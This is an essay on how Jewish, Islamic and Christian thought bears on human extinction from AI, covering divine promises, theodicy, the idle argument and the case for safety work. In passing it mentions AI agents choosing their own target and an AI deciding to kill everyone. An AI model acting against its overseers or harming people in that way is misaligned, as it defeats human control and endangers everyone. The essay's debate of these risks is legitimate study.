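In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is about to place a *khalifa* on earth. The word can mean a deputy, and many Muslims understand it to mean that human beings govern the earth on God's behalf. Some early commentators took it to mean a successor, either because human beings replaced earlier inhabitants of the earth or because each generation replaces the last. The angels object that human beings will spread corruption and shed blood. God doesn't deny this, but replies that he knows what they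 do not.

In Qur'an 33:72, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. Human beings accept it, and God calls them unjust and ignorant. Commentators usually identify the trust as the duty to obey God, with reward or punishment to follow. The refusal makes sense only if it is possible to fail badly, and the people who accepted did not understand that risk.

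According to Qur'an 30:41, corruption has appeared on land and sea because of what people's hands have done, so that God may let them taste some of the consequences and they may turn back. Early commentators related this to drought and failed harvests, and modern Muslims often apply it to pollution. The words "some of" suggest that God holds back the rest. If he wants people to turn back, he also has a reason not to let them all die, since the dead can't mend their ways. This argument rests on one verse's statement of purpose, though, so it should carry less weight than the signs.

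In the best-known Islamic saying on precaution, a man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. Scholars have disagreed about the hadith's authenticity. Al-Tirmidhi, who recorded it in the ninth century, knew only one chain of narrators for this version and reported that an earlier critic had rejected it. Al-Albani, an influential twentieth-century hadith scholar, graded it *hasan*, or good, which is one step below sound.

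Al-Bukhari records another story with the same lesson. The caliph Umar was on his way to Syria when he heard of plague there and decided to turn back. One of his commanders asked whether he was running away from God's decree. Umar answered that he was running from God's decree to God's decree. He explained that if a man has a green hillside and a bare one, he grazes his camels by God's decree whichever he chooses. Believing that God has settled the outcome therefore gave Umar no reason to walk into the plague. The same reasoning would apply to a company deciding whether to release an AI it could not control.

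Muhammad also said that if the Hour comes while someone is holding a palm shoot, he should plant it if he can. Ahmad ibn Hanbal recorded this saying, as did al-Bukhari in a less strict collection than his main one, and al-Albani graded it sound. A palm takes years to bear fruit, so nobody would eat from this one. Al-Munawi, a commentator who died in 1621, took the saying to mean that people should keep the earth flourishing until the end of its appointed time. On his reading, even a Muslim who is sure the Hour is near has no excuse to stop looking after the world.

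### What rabbis and Muslim scholars have said about AI

Few rabbis have written directly about extinction from AI. In *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, Hollander (2026) complains that the Jewish discussions he has seen are largely about philosophical questions, such as what it means to be human. He wants Jews to work out what it would take to protect humanity, and to campaign for it.

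Other recent statements support his view. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone warns that people who credit AI with emotions or a soul may turn a tool into an idol. The Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis discussed in *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) do regard the technology as a threat, but to the social fabric.

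Student (2026), in *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, compares AI with the first metalworking in Genesis and argues that all other conclusions follow from the premise that AI is a tool. But OpenAI's agents picked their own target in July, the month after his article appeared, which no iron sword has ever done. Student's premise is more persuasive as a claim about responsibility. If AI is a tool, the people who make it must answer for what it does, as Adam had to answer for the garden.

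Those who mention extinction tend to doubt it or pass over it. Mois Navon, a rabbi and former senior engineer at the car technology company Mobileye, attended a private meeting of religious figures convened by Anthropic. In ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), he acknowledges dangers but does not accept the horror scenarios about AI agents. Mosaic's *What Artificial Intelligence Has in Store for Judaism* (2024) includes threats to human safety among the challenges of AI, then turns to what will happen to traditional Judaism.

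Evolve's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Reconstructionist movement, gives a more definite answer. It strongly doubts that AI threatens human existence, arguing that ChatGPT is less capable than its developers claim and that predictions of superintelligence rest on the old trend of computers doubling in speed every two years. Neither reason has held up well. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and Hubinger's worry is about whether anyone can align a superintelligence, which has little to do with chip speed. The paper's recommendation of mandatory evaluation for new AI systems has held up better.

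A contributor to Jewish Journal's *Can We Train This Cute Baby Tiger* takes the danger more seriously, and compares people making AI in their own image to God making Adam and Eve. In both cases the creatures may disobey, and ours may also be deadly. The comparison fits the risk of disobedience but not the danger to the maker, because Adam and Eve could not have killed God.

Religious authority has been a prominent concern among Muslim scholars. In August 2025, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious rulings, hosted muftis from many countries at a conference in Cairo on what makes a sound mufti in the age of AI. It is unclear how many Muslim scholars have addressed extinction itself. The story of Umar and the plague would be a good starting point for doing so.

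### What each tradition guarantees

A Muslim who accepts the hadiths about the Hour has a firmer guarantee against extinction by AI than a Jew who relies on the oath to Noah. The hadiths describe people who will be alive at the end, while the oath binds only God. For an equally firm guarantee, a Jew has to add Jeremiah's promise that Israel will endure, or Rabbi Yehoshua's view that redemption will come whether or not people deserve it. These are respectable grounds, but Judaism has never required anyone to accept a particular account of how history will end, and Maimonides advised people not to dwell on the details.

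Neither guarantee would save many lives. Abaye taught that every generation contains at least thirty-six righteous people who greet the divine presence. If that is true until the redemption, at least thirty-six people will be alive until then. The Shia saying about the last imam would hold with only two people alive. The Sunni signs require more people, though they include a battle that kills ninety-nine of every hundred fighters.

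Jews and Muslims differ more over what human effort can achieve. In Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi's view, people who live well can bring the redemption forward, so a Jew who helps to prevent a catastrophe may also be helping to bring history to a happy end sooner. A Muslim can't change when the Hour comes, because God has fixed its date and told nobody. She still ties her camel and plants the palm shoot, because God has told her to look after what he has given her and has not told her that she will keep it.

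## Would self-inflicted extinction count against belief in God?

A believer may doubt that God has promised to preserve humanity and still think he is too good to let it destroy itself. If she is right, humanity's self-destruction would prove that no such God exists. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion must find a reason why a good God might permit extinction, but can then no longer treat God's goodness as a guarantee that humanity will survive.

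A theodicy is an attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits evil. Philosophers devised most theodicies with murders, wars, diseases and earthquakes in mind. Extinction through AI would be unlike these. A few people would bring it about, probably without meaning to, and it would kill billions who had no say. Nobody would be left on earth to learn from it or repent.

Self-inflicted extinction is also hard to classify. *God, Evil, and Justification* describes one definition of moral evils as those that people bring about intentionally, such as robbery at gunpoint. A fatal AI accident would be closer to negligence. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) uses negligence to explain even what look like natural evils, comparing them to the harm children suffer when their parents neglect them. In one version, the negligent parties are aliens who could have steered evolution on earth and culpably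 failed to. In an AI disaster, people would be to blame. But the paper assumes that free will explains the evils people cause, and extinction makes that explanation harder to defend.

Extinction would be peculiar evidence because nobody would be alive to consider it. Suppose a woman is 50% confident that a good God exists. She thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone this century if he exists, and a 10% chance if he doesn't. By Bayes's theorem, extinction should lower her confidence to 0.005 ÷ 0.055, or about 9%, while humanity's survival through the century should raise it to about 52%. John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, pointed out in 1960 that people will find out if there is life with God after death, but nobody will ever discover that death is the end.

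The better the reasons God might have for permitting extinction, the closer her 1% estimate should be to 10%, and the less either outcome should change her belief in God.

### Would it be worse than what God already allows?

Riedener points out that if God already permits so much misery, he could permit extinction too. This is hard to dispute as a claim about possibility. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan refuses to accept any final harmony that depends on the suffering of one tortured child. A believer who has an answer to Ivan may not need a new one for extinction. All eight billion people now alive will die anyway, and many will suffer more than they would in a quick catastrophe.

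The usual reply is that extinction would defeat God's purpose, which past evils did not do. Riedener credits the philosopher Felix Koch with one version of this reply, that it would have been futile for Jesus to redeem humanity if God let it perish two thousand years later. But if redemption means eternal life, the billions of people God had already saved would still have it, so redeeming them would not have been futile.

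The reply is stronger if God also wants something on earth. Aquinas thought that human beings are the only bodily creatures who bear God's image. In Riedener's account of Aquinas, a world without humans would lack its most valuable part, even if other animals were still living contentedly. The Black Death caused no comparable loss. Someone who shares Aquinas's view therefore has a reason to think God less likely to permit extinction than a plague, though not to think he would never permit it.

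### A free choice that ends all others

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in the 1970s that even an all-powerful God might be unable to create free people who never did wrong. With this argument, called the free-will defence, Plantinga wanted to show that God and evil can both exist, without claiming to know why God permits any particular evil. This limited defence covers extinction, since people could freely build a machine that kills everyone.

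Free will may explain why God would let people build a dangerous AI, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why God would let the AI work. In 1978 the philosopher Steven Boër suggested that God could leave people free to choose evil and arrange coincidences that prevented the harm. For example, if an engineer recklessly started a fatal program, a chip could fail. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, has argued that people would have little real responsibility for one another if they could not do serious harm. But if God blocked only extinction, they would keep nearly all of that responsibility, because they could still start wars and neglect their children.

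Peter van Inwagen, another American philosopher, argues that God must permit some horrors, but that there is no smallest number that would serve God's purpose. Any limit God sets is therefore arbitrary, and someone can always ask why he did not prevent one more. This is a good answer for most evils, but the line between a few survivors and none is not arbitrary, so God could reasonably set a limit there. A believer who thinks he has done so would still have to explain why he allows all the deaths that stop short of extinction.

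If God permits evil because he values free choice on earth, it is also odd that he would let a few people use theirs to cause extinction and so end everyone else's. Gordon Kaufman, a Harvard theologian who wrote about nuclear weapons in the 1980s, thought that human actions can strengthen or weaken people's power to act in future. James (2025) explains in *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* that Kaufman saw that people could now act in a way that prevented any human being from ever acting again.

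If the AI decided to kill, a defender might count it as another free agent. Plantinga similarly suggested that natural disasters might be the work of fallen angels. But the defender would then have to believe that software has free will and that God valued its freedom above humanity's survival.

### Suffering that nobody survives to learn from

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), Hick argued that God made people immature and placed them in a hard world, rather than a paradise, so that they could become brave and generous through their own efforts. Hick called this soul-making. He thought even undeserved and apparently pointless suffering had a use, because people would feel little sympathy for victims if they knew the victims deserved their pain.

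The danger of extinction fits this account well. People trying to prevent an AI disaster need honesty, patience and a willingness to cooperate with rivals, and they would need these virtues less if God had made the disaster impossible. Extinction itself fits badly, because nobody would be left on earth to feel sympathy for the victims or do better next time.

Hick could answer that soul-making continues after death. He thought that hardly anyone completes it in this life and that God will eventually bring everyone to perfection. James similarly suggests that the earth may be a place for testing people's capacity to choose the good, which God would perfect in another realm. On this view extinction would move everyone to the next stage at once. But if people can grow just as well in the next stage, it is unclear why God needed a dangerous earth. If they can't, extinction would deprive them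 of something important.

Some recent theodicies give people a larger part in God's work. *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy* (Ron 2026) draws on Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi, for the idea that God wanted his creatures to take part in creating the world. *Evolution, Evil, Co-Creation and the Value of the World* (Attfield 2024) considers the extinction of species alongside the possibility that human beings are fallible co-creators. If God wants real partners, he has a reason to leave the world unfinished and let them make mistakes, but much less reason to let them make one that kills them all before the work is done.

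### Reasons that people could not know

The philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. He argued that because nobody can think of a good that would justify this, there probably isn't one. Sceptical theists, including Stephen Wykstra and Michael Bergmann, reply that people can't judge this, because God's knowledge so far exceeds theirs that they should not expect to see his reasons. Similarly, a camper who sees no midges in a tent should not conclude that there are none.

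This reply works as well for extinction as for the fawn. People may be unable to see the good that justifies an evil, however large the evil is and however few survivors it leaves. But the reply raises a serious problem, because if extinction might serve some hidden good, perhaps nobody should try to prevent it. Riedener sensibly answers that people cannot be guided by God's unfathomable values and have to act on the norms they have been given.

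The other problem is more serious for anyone who relies on a divine promise that humanity will survive. In 2010 the philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued that if God may have unknown reasons for permitting any evil, he may also have unknown reasons for lying. Sceptical theists can reply that a perfect being would never lie. But then they claim to know at least one thing God would never do for the sake of a hidden good, and a critic can ask why letting humanity be wiped out is not another.

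### One life at a time

Marilyn McCord Adams, an American philosopher and Episcopal priest, argued in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999) that God must be good to each person, not just make the world good overall. She was concerned with evils so bad that suffering or committing them gives a person reason to doubt whether their life can be worth living. Later happiness might outweigh such an evil, but Adams wanted God to defeat it by making it part of a whole that is better for including it, as an ugly patch of colour can improve a painting. She believed God could do this because in Christ he had suffered horrors himself. After death, people would recognise their worst moments as a point of closeness to him and would not wish them away.

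Of the four accounts, Adams's handles the deaths best. God would deal with each of the eight billion victims individually, and nobody would have to survive on earth or learn a lesson. But her account depends completely on a life after death. Adams also did not claim to explain why God permits horrors, so her account gives a believer no way to estimate whether God would permit this one.

Adams's account helps less with what would be lost beyond the lives of those who die. Extinction would also end every language and science, and the generations who would have followed would never exist. These losses are not harms within any one person's life, so there is no life in which God could defeat them. Adams could say that people who never exist need nothing from God, but God would still have lost whatever he wanted from their history.

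She also raised a difficulty for the free-will defence that applies especially to AI. People can cause far more suffering than they can imagine, so they cannot take full responsibility for it. An engineer who gambles with eight billion lives cannot really imagine eight billion deaths, so it is hard to defend God by saying that he respected the engineer's choice.

### What theologians made of the bomb

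Theologians had already had to consider self-inflicted extinction because of nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s the writer Philip Toynbee argued that giving in to the Soviet Union would be better than nuclear war. Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury, replied, as quoted in *The Politics of Fear* (1960), that for all he knew it was "within the providence of God that the human race should destroy itself". Time magazine reported bitter debate over his reply, even among Christians. Fisher added that plenty of scripture implies that the human race will not last for ever. That is true, but the biblical writers expected God to end history, so Fisher still needed a reason to think that God might leave that to people.

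Few theologians pursued the question. Bauckham (1985), in *Theology after Hiroshima*, called the power to end human history radically new but found only a handful of theological works about it. John Austin Baker, the Bishop of Salisbury, noticed the same neglect when the Church of England's General Synod debated nuclear weapons in February 1983. Baker (1983), in *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that 8.5% of the words spoken, by the most generous count, had anything to do with theology or Christian ethics.

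The letters Baker received were more theological. Some correspondents said that God would miraculously prevent a nuclear war, others that such a war would be God's will, and others that God would protect Britain if it disarmed. He saw that people who believed any of these things had no need to worry about what governments did. He thought it slightly megalomaniac to treat the ruin of one small planet as the end of the world in the biblical sense, since God might have made other creatures in his image elsewhere. He also denied that Christians could interpret nuclear war as Armageddon, God's final defeat of evil. In Revelation God causes the destruction, and Baker did not believe that evil could be defeated by force.

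Baker concluded that resurrection, judgment and eternal life adequately cover any fate people could bring upon themselves. The American theologian Stanley Hauerwas took a similar view when he criticised his own Methodist bishops for a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. EPPC's *The Hauerwas Theses* (1987) quotes him as calling it a form of atheism to assume that life loses all meaning if the species dies. He said Christians have a destiny from God that even the death of the species cannot take away.

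If Baker and Hauerwas are right, extinction would not defeat God. They explain why a Christian could face it without despair, but not why God would permit it. Even if God replaced what was lost with something better, people could still ask why God did not prevent the loss.

### Kaufman rebuilds the idea of God

Kaufman thought that trust in a sovereign God had become dangerous. He first set out the argument in a presidential address to the American Academy of Religion, published as *Nuclear Eschatology and the Study of Religion* (1983), and developed it in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985). Christians had been able to look forward to the end of history because they believed it would be God's triumph over evil. A nuclear war, by contrast, would be a human act that destroyed everything people valued and left no possibility of redemption. A believer who trusted God to prevent it, or to put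 it right afterwards, would fail to face the danger or take responsibility for it.

Kaufman therefore wanted to change the idea of God. He believed that people cannot know what God is in himself, and that they have always constructed their ideas of him to make sense of their lives. He thought theologians should judge such an idea partly by whether it makes people more humane and reminds them of their limits. He proposed that "God" should refer to the evolutionary and historical process that has produced life and human freedom, rather than to a ruler who might intervene. He saw the saving work of this process wherever people are reconciled or healed. On this view, nuclear war would be a terrible setback for God, and only people could prevent it.

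Kaufman's critics objected on several grounds. James doubts that divine and human action compete in the way Kaufman supposed, and points to the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who holds that God acts by empowering people to act. If so, God's sovereignty is no reason to do less to prevent a war. This is a good defence of human responsibility, but it makes the problem of evil harder, because God would also empower people who start wars. James also thinks calm confidence in the final triumph of good is better than constant urgency.

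Others worried about how believing in Kaufman's God would affect people. In *A Critical and Comparative Analysis of Jürgen Moltmann's and Gordon Kaufman's Environmental Theologies* (2019), Floyd asks whether people who expect no redemption might simply live for today. He also reports that Carol P. Christ, a feminist scholar of religion, found Kaufman's ideal of self-sacrifice masochistic, given how much many people already have to suffer. These objections matter more for Kaufman than for most theologians because he recommended his idea of God for its effects.

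The main weakness of Kaufman's argument is that even if trust in God's protection makes people careless, it doesn't follow that God won't protect them. Kaufman could answer that nobody can know whether God will, so theologians have only practical grounds to go on. A Christian who thinks God has revealed himself will reject that premise, as McLaughlin did when he argued from what God has announced.

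In later books Kaufman identified God with creativity. Snyder Belousek, in *God, Evil, and Nonviolence*, calls this the antithesis of the traditional doctrine of creation, because it makes God inseparable from the world. Kaufman accepted that creativity would continue without human beings and produce other kinds of beauty, so extinction would not count against belief in his God. But he avoids the problem by giving up the belief that caused it, since a process cannot choose to permit an evil or grieve over one.

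### The God who gave up his power

Hans Jonas, who wanted people to heed prophecies of doom, kept the idea of a God who cares. The Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. In a 1984 lecture in Tübingen, *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*, he told a myth he had invented. In the beginning, God gave himself up entirely to the adventure of a changing world and kept no power to steer it. Life appeared, and eventually human beings, who know good from evil. From then on, God's own fate depended on what they did, and he could only hope and suffer with them.

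Jonas argued for this by elimination. People can't believe all at once that God is perfectly good, that he is all-powerful and that they can understand him at all. A Jew cannot give up God's goodness. Nor can a Jew give up the belief that people can understand God, because God has made his will known in the Torah, so Jonas gave up God's omnipotence. He also rejected the idea that God kept his power but chose not to use it. He thought a good God with that power would have broken his own rule and worked a miracle at Auschwitz. Since no miracle came, Jonas concluded that God had been unable to intervene.

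Jonas's step from God's silence to his inability to intervene is weak. A sceptical theist would say that God had reasons for his silence that nobody can see. Jonas would reply that such a God is unintelligible, but people can understand a good deal about someone without knowing all his reasons. Jonas also argues that total power makes no sense because power needs something to resist it. This argument is weaker still, since an all-powerful God could create things that resist him and remain able to overcome them.

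If Jonas was right, extinction through AI would be the failure of everything God had hoped for, and would not show that he was cruel or indifferent. But Jonas's God seems to have broken Jonas's own rule against gambling with humanity's existence, since he began a world in which humanity might be lost and left himself no means of saving it. Jonas could reply that God risked only himself, since nobody else existed yet. But the people who came later have been harmed by the gamble too.

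Other Jewish thinkers responded to the Holocaust without giving up as much as Jonas did. Before discussing Jonas's lecture, *Powerlessness of God?* recalls Emil Fackenheim, who heard in Auschwitz a command to keep the Jewish people and their faith alive, so as not to hand Hitler a posthumous victory. Fackenheim's God can still give commands. *In the Horizon of the Powerless God* objects that Jonas makes God impersonal and leaves him with no real relation to the world. This is a little unfair, because Jonas's God suffers and cares, though he cannot do anything for anyone.

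A believer who accepts Jonas's God has to give up most of the assurances that Jews, Christians and Muslims have found in their scriptures. The oath to Noah is pointless if God could not send another flood. Such a God cannot have parted the Red Sea, and Jonas admitted that his view conflicts with the Bible's account of God rescuing Israel with a mighty hand. This God also could not bring history to an appointed end or raise the dead. Hick and Adams could both say that God would make things right for the victims of extinction, but Jonas could not, because the lack of power that clears his God of blame for their deaths also leaves God unable to do anything for them afterwards.

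## If God will preserve humanity, is there any reason to work against AI extinction?

If a believer is satisfied that God has promised to keep humanity alive until the end he has appointed, whether she should still do anything about AI depends on a puzzle that Greek philosophers called the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero gives an example in *De Fato* (44 BC). If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other must be your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. By the same reasoning, if God has decreed that humanity will survive or that it won't, there is no point in making AI safe.

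The argument proves too much because, as Cicero notes, it works just as well without fate. It needs only the assumption that "you will recover" is already true or already false. If it were sound, an atheist who thinks there is a fact about whether humanity will survive AI would have as little reason to act as the believer. The people building AI would have as little reason to continue, since it would also be already true or already false that superintelligence will arrive.

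Origen took up the argument in the third century in *Against Celsus*, while defending biblical prophecy. Celsus, a pagan critic, had complained that if Jesus was God and foretold that his disciples would betray him, then God had turned his own companions into traitors. Origen replied that a prediction does not cause what it predicts. Jesus could foretell the betrayal because Judas was going to commit it, and Judas could have done otherwise. Origen then quotes a parody of the argument about the doctor, which says that if God has decreed that a man will have children, he will have them whether or not he sleeps with a woman, so he need not sleep with one. That is obviously wrong, and Origen says the same reasoning fails for the patient. If he is going to recover through medicine, someone has to call the doctor, and the call is not in vain.

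The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus had given much the same reply more than four centuries earlier. Cicero reports that he distinguished two kinds of fated event. Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. But Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent, so if he is fated to wrestle, someone is also fated to wrestle him. Chrysippus thought recovery was like wrestling, and that calling the doctor was as much a part of fate as getting better. (The sceptic Carneades was not satisfied. He argued that if fate settled everything, nothing would be in our power, and that since some things are, fate does not settle everything.)

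Human survival might be like the wrestling match, which can't happen without an opponent, or like the date of Socrates's death, which is fixed whatever he does. Origen's parody about a man fated to have children works because there is only one way to have them. Humanity could survive AI in several ways. Engineers might learn to align it, it might turn out to be harmless, or God might intervene. So Origen's argument shows only that safety work could matter, not that it does. He was also defending predictions rather than promises. If God merely foresees that humanity will survive, he may foresee it because people took precautions. If he promises it, he undertakes to bring it about even if they don't.

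### A promise to everyone on board

The New Testament has a story about people in danger who receive such a promise. In chapter 27 of USCCB's *Acts of the Apostles*, Paul is a prisoner on a ship bound for Italy. When it reaches Crete, late in the sailing season, he warns that if they sail on, they will lose the cargo, the ship and some of their lives. The centurion in charge listens to the pilot and the ship's owner instead. A storm catches them and drives them for many days, until they give up hope. Paul then tells them that an angel has visited him. He says that he must stand before Caesar and that God will save everyone on board for his sake, though they will lose the ship.

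On the fourteenth night the sailors sense that land is near and try to escape in the dinghy, pretending they are going to lay out anchors. Paul tells the centurion and his soldiers, "Unless these men stay with the ship, you cannot be saved." The soldiers cut the dinghy loose. The next day the ship runs aground and starts to break up, and all 276 people reach the shore, some of them on planks.

Paul evidently did not think that God's promise made the sailors unnecessary. Adam Clarke, a Methodist commentator, explains that the promise was conditional on the passengers using every means God had given them, and only the sailors knew how to work the ship. Calvin, commenting on *Acts 27:21-32*, thought that God could have saved the passengers without the sailors, but that people must not ignore the means he has chosen. He draws a comparison with King Hezekiah, to whom God had promised that Jerusalem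 would not fall. If Hezekiah had opened the gates to the enemy, Calvin says, Isaiah would have cried out that he was destroying himself and the city.

Matthew Henry's commentary, abridged in Bible Hub's *Acts 27:31*, adds that people who claim God's protection without using the means they have are testing him rather than trusting him. Jesus says something similar in Matthew 4, when the devil invites him to jump off the Temple and quotes a psalm promising that God's angels will catch him.

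Clarke and Calvin differ over how much the soldiers achieved. On Clarke's view, people might have drowned if the soldiers had let the sailors go. On Calvin's view, the soldiers had to act as though everything depended on them, but God could have kept his word even if they hadn't.

Neither reading gives much support to someone who wants to rely on a promise of survival and do nothing. Paul had a message from an angel about the people on his ship, which is far more definite than anything the Bible says about AI, and he still made sure that the crew stayed. Nobody has told believers which precaution against AI corresponds to keeping the sailors aboard, but Paul hardly needed an angel to tell him that a ship off a rocky coast needs its crew.

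### Checking the brakes

Riedener, who doubts that the Bible promises humanity's survival, compares extinction with road accidents. If every accident accords with God's will, a Christian driver might find this comforting, or trust that God will reward her care, but she should still stop at red lights and check her brakes as carefully as everyone else. Aquinas held that someone who accidentally kills through lack of due care is in a sense guilty of homicide. Riedener argues that if providence does not excuse carelessness on the road, it is unclear why it should excuse carelessness about extinction.

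This is a good answer to someone with a general confidence that God is in charge, but a weaker one to someone who thinks God has promised to prevent extinction in particular, because God has made no such promise about traffic. But even if God had promised a driver that she would get home alive, she would still have reason to check her brakes, because she could lose a leg or run over a child.

Dominic Roser, a philosopher and economist at the University of Fribourg, thinks faith should make Christians a little less anxious to control things. He argues for this in *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), which he edited with Riedener and Markus Huppenbauer. Effective altruists want to use every chance to improve the world, but the Bible often praises people for letting go. God has Gideon go to war with 300 men when 32,000 were available. Jesus tells his followers not to worry about tomorrow,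 and points to birds that store no food. In Mark 4, a farmer's seed grows while he sleeps, and he does not know how.

Roser tentatively suggests that God wants people to give up some control because he understands the world better than they do, and because doing so teaches them humility. He also suggests that some matters are God's to decide, and that the lifespan of humanity might be one. (A shorter version of the argument, *Control or surrender*, omits this suggestion.) He doesn't conclude that Christians should do nothing. The Bible also praises planning, and he thinks that most people who fail to plan are being thoughtless, not trusting God. But he says that real trust in God must make some difference to how people act, as well as to how they feel.

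In a footnote to his own chapter of the same book, Riedener replies that this position is unstable. He argues that God's existence either calls for full caution or would justify abandoning caution altogether, and he cannot see why it would justify only a certain amount of trust. In the 2021 version of the paper, Riedener was not sure that Roser disagreed with him, and wondered whether Roser would let Christians check their brakes half as often as atheists. By 2022 he was sure, but had softened "half as often" to "somewhat less often".

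Despite what Riedener says, a believer who thinks that God will probably prevent extinction can take a middle position, worrying about it less without ignoring it. Similarly, a mother at a swimming pool with a lifeguard can reasonably watch her son a little less closely than she would at a pool without one, but she would be foolish to stop watching.

Roser's examples are still a poor reason to relax about AI. Gideon sent his men home because God told him to, and God has not told us to scale back work on AI safety. The birds that store no food put no one else in danger, but neglecting AI safety could endanger everyone. And if it is for God to decide how long humanity lasts, that is first of all an objection to the people who are risking its extinction.

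### Would humanity have survived anyway?

Roser has since helped to make a case for working against extinction, as has Bauman, who told Reedy that he trusts God to preserve the earth. In *All The Lives You Can Change*, an introduction to effective altruism for Christians, Roser, Bauman and Zhang (2026) point out that even if God will save humanity from extinction, nobody knows how he will do it. He may do it through people, as he carried out other plans through Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery. A Christian who trusts that extinction will never happen could therefore still conclude that God is calling her to work against it, because her work may be what prevents it.

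This is close to Origen's answer to the idle argument. Judas is an awkward example because he served God's plan by doing wrong, so having a place in the plan does not make an action right. An engineer racing to build a superintelligence could also say that God might be using him.

The blogger Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist, makes a more serious objection in a review of the book, *Christians and effective altruism*. If God is definitely not going to let humanity die out, then humanity would have survived without the Christian's work, so the work would have no counterfactual impact.

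Effective altruists compare causes largely by counterfactual impact. Brennan gives the example of doctors in rich countries, who make relatively little difference, presumably because other doctors would have treated most of their patients. If "God may be using me" is a good reason to work on preventing extinction, a doctor could say that God has chosen her to perform amputations, and almost any career could be justified in the same way. Brennan concludes that the argument preserves the case for working to prevent extinction but undermines effective altruism itself.

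Brennan also thinks the authors apply their argument unevenly. They suggest that planning to save souls on a large scale may be more God's job than ours. But God might have chosen a particular Christian as his means of saving a particular person, and that person's salvation is much less certain than humanity's survival. *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change* says that the authors test effective altruism against belief in a God who is at work in history. Brennan thinks their arguments about extinction read as if they had chosen the conclusion first.

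Origen's reply does not answer this objection, because a person can cause something that would have happened without her. Suppose a pool has a lifeguard who never fails to save a drowning child. A mother who pulls her son out of the deep end has rescued him, but the lifeguard would have done so if she had not. Someone advising her on how to save as many children as possible would send her to a pool with no lifeguard.

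Clarke's reading of Acts gives one reason to work against extinction from AI. If God's promise to preserve humanity depends on people using the means they have, humanity's survival could depend on that work. But a Christian who takes this view can no longer say that extinction is impossible.

She could also say that impact is not the only reason to act. When Haman plans to kill the Jews of Persia, Mordecai urges Queen Esther to plead with the king, and warns that if she keeps silent, help will come from somewhere else but she and her family will perish (Esther 4:14). Riedener's 2022 chapter in *Effective Altruism and Religion* cites this verse in connection with the idea that God wants to achieve his ends through people's virtue. Mordecai seems to think that the Jews will survive whatever Esther does, and that she should risk her life for them anyway. This is a good reason for a Christian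 to do her part, but it doesn't help her decide whether to spend her career on AI, malaria or evangelism, and Brennan's complaint was about how to make that choice.

### Survival at a terrible cost

Brennan mentions a better reply, though only as a possibility. Perhaps God could prevent an engineered disease from killing everyone only by letting civilisation collapse first. Someone who removed the danger in another way would prevent that collapse. Humanity would survive either way, but far more people could survive because of her work.

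Something like this happens in Acts, where God saves everyone on Paul's ship, but they lose the ship and its cargo after two weeks of terror. During the storm, Paul tells them that they would have avoided the loss if they had taken his advice not to sail from Crete. God's promise to save their lives came after they had sailed, and it did not prevent that loss.

We can put rough numbers on the reply. Suppose that without God's help AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that God would certainly prevent this, but in a way that left a billion people dead. The expected number of deaths is then 100 million. If researchers reduced the underlying danger from 10% to 9%, they would save ten million lives in expectation. If there were only a one in ten chance that God's rescue would involve a billion deaths, and otherwise no one would die, they would save one million. Effective altruists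 could compare this figure with the number of lives the same money would save from malaria, so they can accept the reply without giving up their method.

One might ask why an all-powerful God would have to accept such harm. Brennan contrasts engineered diseases with asteroids, which God could keep away from the earth. A dangerous AI would also come from people's choices, so if God is unwilling to override those choices, he has fewer ways to stop it. Open theists should therefore take this reply especially seriously. A Molinist would say that God could have put a more careful engineer in charge, and a Thomist would say that he could have moved the same engineer to notice the fault. But both know from history that God does not always choose the painless way.

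Guesses about God's methods could also be used to argue against preventing a disaster. He might be planning to use a small AI disaster to frighten people into preventing a larger one, in which case preventing the small one could do harm. But a believer has no evidence that any particular disaster has this purpose, and it would be monstrous to let people die on the chance that it did.

### Being 90% sure

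So far, these replies have mostly granted that humanity's survival is certain. Few believers have good reason to be so sure. Someone who relies on a promise has to believe that God exists, that the passage she has in mind really is a promise, that it is about people living on earth and not about the resurrection, and that it has no unstated conditions. If she is 97% sure of each of these, given the ones before it, she should be about 89% sure of all four. (God might also prevent extinction without having promised to, so her confidence that he would prevent it could be a little higher.)

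If a believer is 90% confident that God will preserve humanity, a 10% risk of extinction from AI falls to 1%, or 83 million expected deaths among 8.3 billion people, roughly the population of Germany. The table shows how the result changes with her confidence. The last column gives the expected number of lives people would save by reducing the underlying risk from 10% to 9%.

| Confidence that God would prevent extinction | Remaining risk | Expected deaths | Lives saved by reducing the danger by a tenth |
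|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 830 million | 83 million |
| 50% | 5% | 415 million | 41.5 million |
| 90% | 1% | 83 million | 8.3 million |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8.3 million | 830,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 83,000 | 8,300 |

For a believer who is 90% sure that God will preserve humanity, preventing extinction is worth a tenth of what it is worth to someone who expects no help from God. That may still be more good than she could do in any other way. If she is 99.99% sure, she could probably do more good by preventing malaria, which kills about 600,000 people every year and can be prevented by proven methods. Brennan's objection is therefore sound for someone almost certain of the promise, but not for someone with ordinary doubts.

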